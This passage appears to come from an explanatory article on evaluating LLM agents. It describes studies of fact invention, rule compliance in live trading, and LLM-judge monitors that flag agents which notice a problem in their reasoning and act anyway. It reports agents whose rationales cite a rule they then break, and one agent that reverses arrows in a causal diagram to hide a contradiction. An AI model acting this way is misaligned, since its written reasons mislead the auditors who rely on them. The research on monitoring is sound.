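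Agents that invented fewer facts didn't reliably make better decisions. On the shop tasks, Gemini 3.0 Flash invented facts in 24.0% of its runs and had the highest decision score, 54.8%. Qwen-3 235B invented facts in only 6.0% of its runs but scored 38.0% on decisions. Gemini also opened more of the relevant pages, so these results don't show that inventing facts helped it.

*LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared five models trading cryptocurrencies and US stocks in live markets with imaginary money. The models made decisions every four hours from 13 April to 13 May 2026. Live trading removes the risk that a model has memorised the outcome, but a month is a short time to judge investment performance.

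In one version, each agent had to follow a set of trading rules and explain how it had applied them. An LLM judge scored the explanations for identifying the relevant rules and handling conflicts between them. A program checked separately whether the agent's actions complied. The results were:

| Model | Explanation score | Compliance score | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.882 | 0.872 | 3.50% |
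| Grok 4.20 | 0.775 | 0.751 | 3.09% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.677 | 0.634 | 5.74% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.623 | 0.847 | 5.77% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.511 | 0.612 | 4.42% |

The two models with the highest explanation scores had the lowest returns. The correlation between explanation score and return is about −0.57, but with only five models, its 95% interval runs from −0.97 to 0.63. Higher explanation scores could go with much lower returns, somewhat higher returns, or no difference in returns.

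Compliance is a better measure of these decisions than return because it doesn't depend on later price movements. As one would hope, it correlates with the explanation score, at about 0.64, but with only five models, the true correlation could be almost anything. The clearest exception is DeepSeek-V3.2, which followed the rules much better than GPT-5.4 but scored slightly lower on explanation. Many of its compliant decisions included little explicit checking, and some relied on an incorrect account of its own portfolio.

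GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max often broke the limit on holdings of a single asset. Their rationales mentioned the rule, but the models miscalculated what their holdings would be after the trade. An auditor who checked only for a mention of the rule would have passed these rationales.

In another version, agents could search a large collection of tools. Zhao and colleagues combined several measures of tool use, including whether the agent's reasoning reflected the tools' output, into one score. Of the four models with a score, Grok 4.20 had the lowest (0.760) but earned the highest return. The score also covers factors such as failed calls, so this comparison doesn't isolate evidence grounding.

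The models' ranking by return changed repeatedly during the month, while their ranking by tool use never did. The researchers see this stability as a strength of measuring the process, but a stable ranking is evidence that the measure is reliable, not that it is valid.

### Agents that notice a problem and carry on

A narrower check may work better than a general score. In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) looked for cases where a coding agent states a problem in its reasoning and then acts without resolving it. The purchasing agent would do this if it wrote that supplier A would cause stockouts on 4% of deliveries, noted that this broke the 2% limit, and ordered from A anyway.

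In one case, an agent had to work out a causal diagram in which nothing could cause the variable U. Its analysis produced two arrows pointing to U. The agent noted that this contradicted the instructions, then reversed the arrows without investigating why the analysis had gone wrong. It failed the task.

The researchers collected 44 trajectories from an agent built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which failed 28 of its tasks and passed 16. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each trajectory and flagged any passage that fitted the definition. For comparison, the researchers had the same model judge coherence in general, and had a program count words such as "but", "wait" and "contradicts". They then repeated the tests on 43 trajectories from Gemma4-31B. The published rates give these counts:

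| Method | Qwen failures flagged | Qwen successes flagged | Gemma failures flagged | Gemma successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unresolved problem | 15 of 28 | 1 of 16 | 9 of 26 | 3 of 17 |
| Many conflict words | 19 of 28 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 26 | 6 of 17 |
| General coherence judge | 26 of 28 | 12 of 16 | 21 of 26 | 11 of 17 |

For Qwen, the specific check caught 54% of failures and raised one false alarm. The general coherence judge caught nearly all the failures but also flagged three quarters of the successes, so a flag from it was weak evidence of failure. Both judges used the same model, so the difference between them came entirely from their instructions.

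As with the human forecasters, a mismatch between the written reasons and the decision was a useful warning sign.

The evidence is still limited. With Gemma, the specific check flagged 35% of failures and 18% of successes, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.31). Thirteen of the Gemma trajectories contained no written reasoning for the judge to read, which explains part of the drop. The definition and examples also came from work with Qwen. Three of the flagged Qwen failures appeared as examples in the judge's instructions, but removing them hardly changed the result.

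Counting conflict words predicted failure on Qwen about as well as the specific check did. Of the 16 trajectories with the most conflict words, 14 failed, compared with 15 of the 16 that the judge flagged. The judge might therefore be responding partly to wording. To test this, the researchers had Claude rewrite the reasoning in eight flagged trajectories to soften the conflict words, and the judge still flagged all eight. But they didn't compare the judge's flags with human labels, so the flags may predict failure without always identifying the pattern in the definition.

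Task difficulty could also explain much of the link. A hard task gives an agent more problems to mention and more chances to fail. Each analysis used one model but compared different tasks, so a flag may have reflected a hard task as much as a bad decision. Running each task many times and comparing the agent's successes with its failures on the same task would separate the two. A shop could do the same by giving its agent one supplier file twenty times, provided the agent's choices varied.

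The high failure rate makes the flags look more dependable than they would be for an agent that fails less often. Suppose the purchasing agent makes 1,000 orders and 100 are bad. At the rates found for Qwen, the check would flag about 54 bad orders and 56 good ones, so only about half of its flags would be correct. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from one flag among 16 successes. It could plausibly be as high as 30%, in which case the check would flag 270 good orders along with the 54 bad ones.

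The warnings also came late. In the Qwen failures that the judge flagged, the first flag appeared a median of 84% of the way through the trajectory, with nine steps left. By then a coding agent may have spent hours on a failing approach. The purchasing agent places its order at the end, so even a late warning could give the shop time to stop the purchase.
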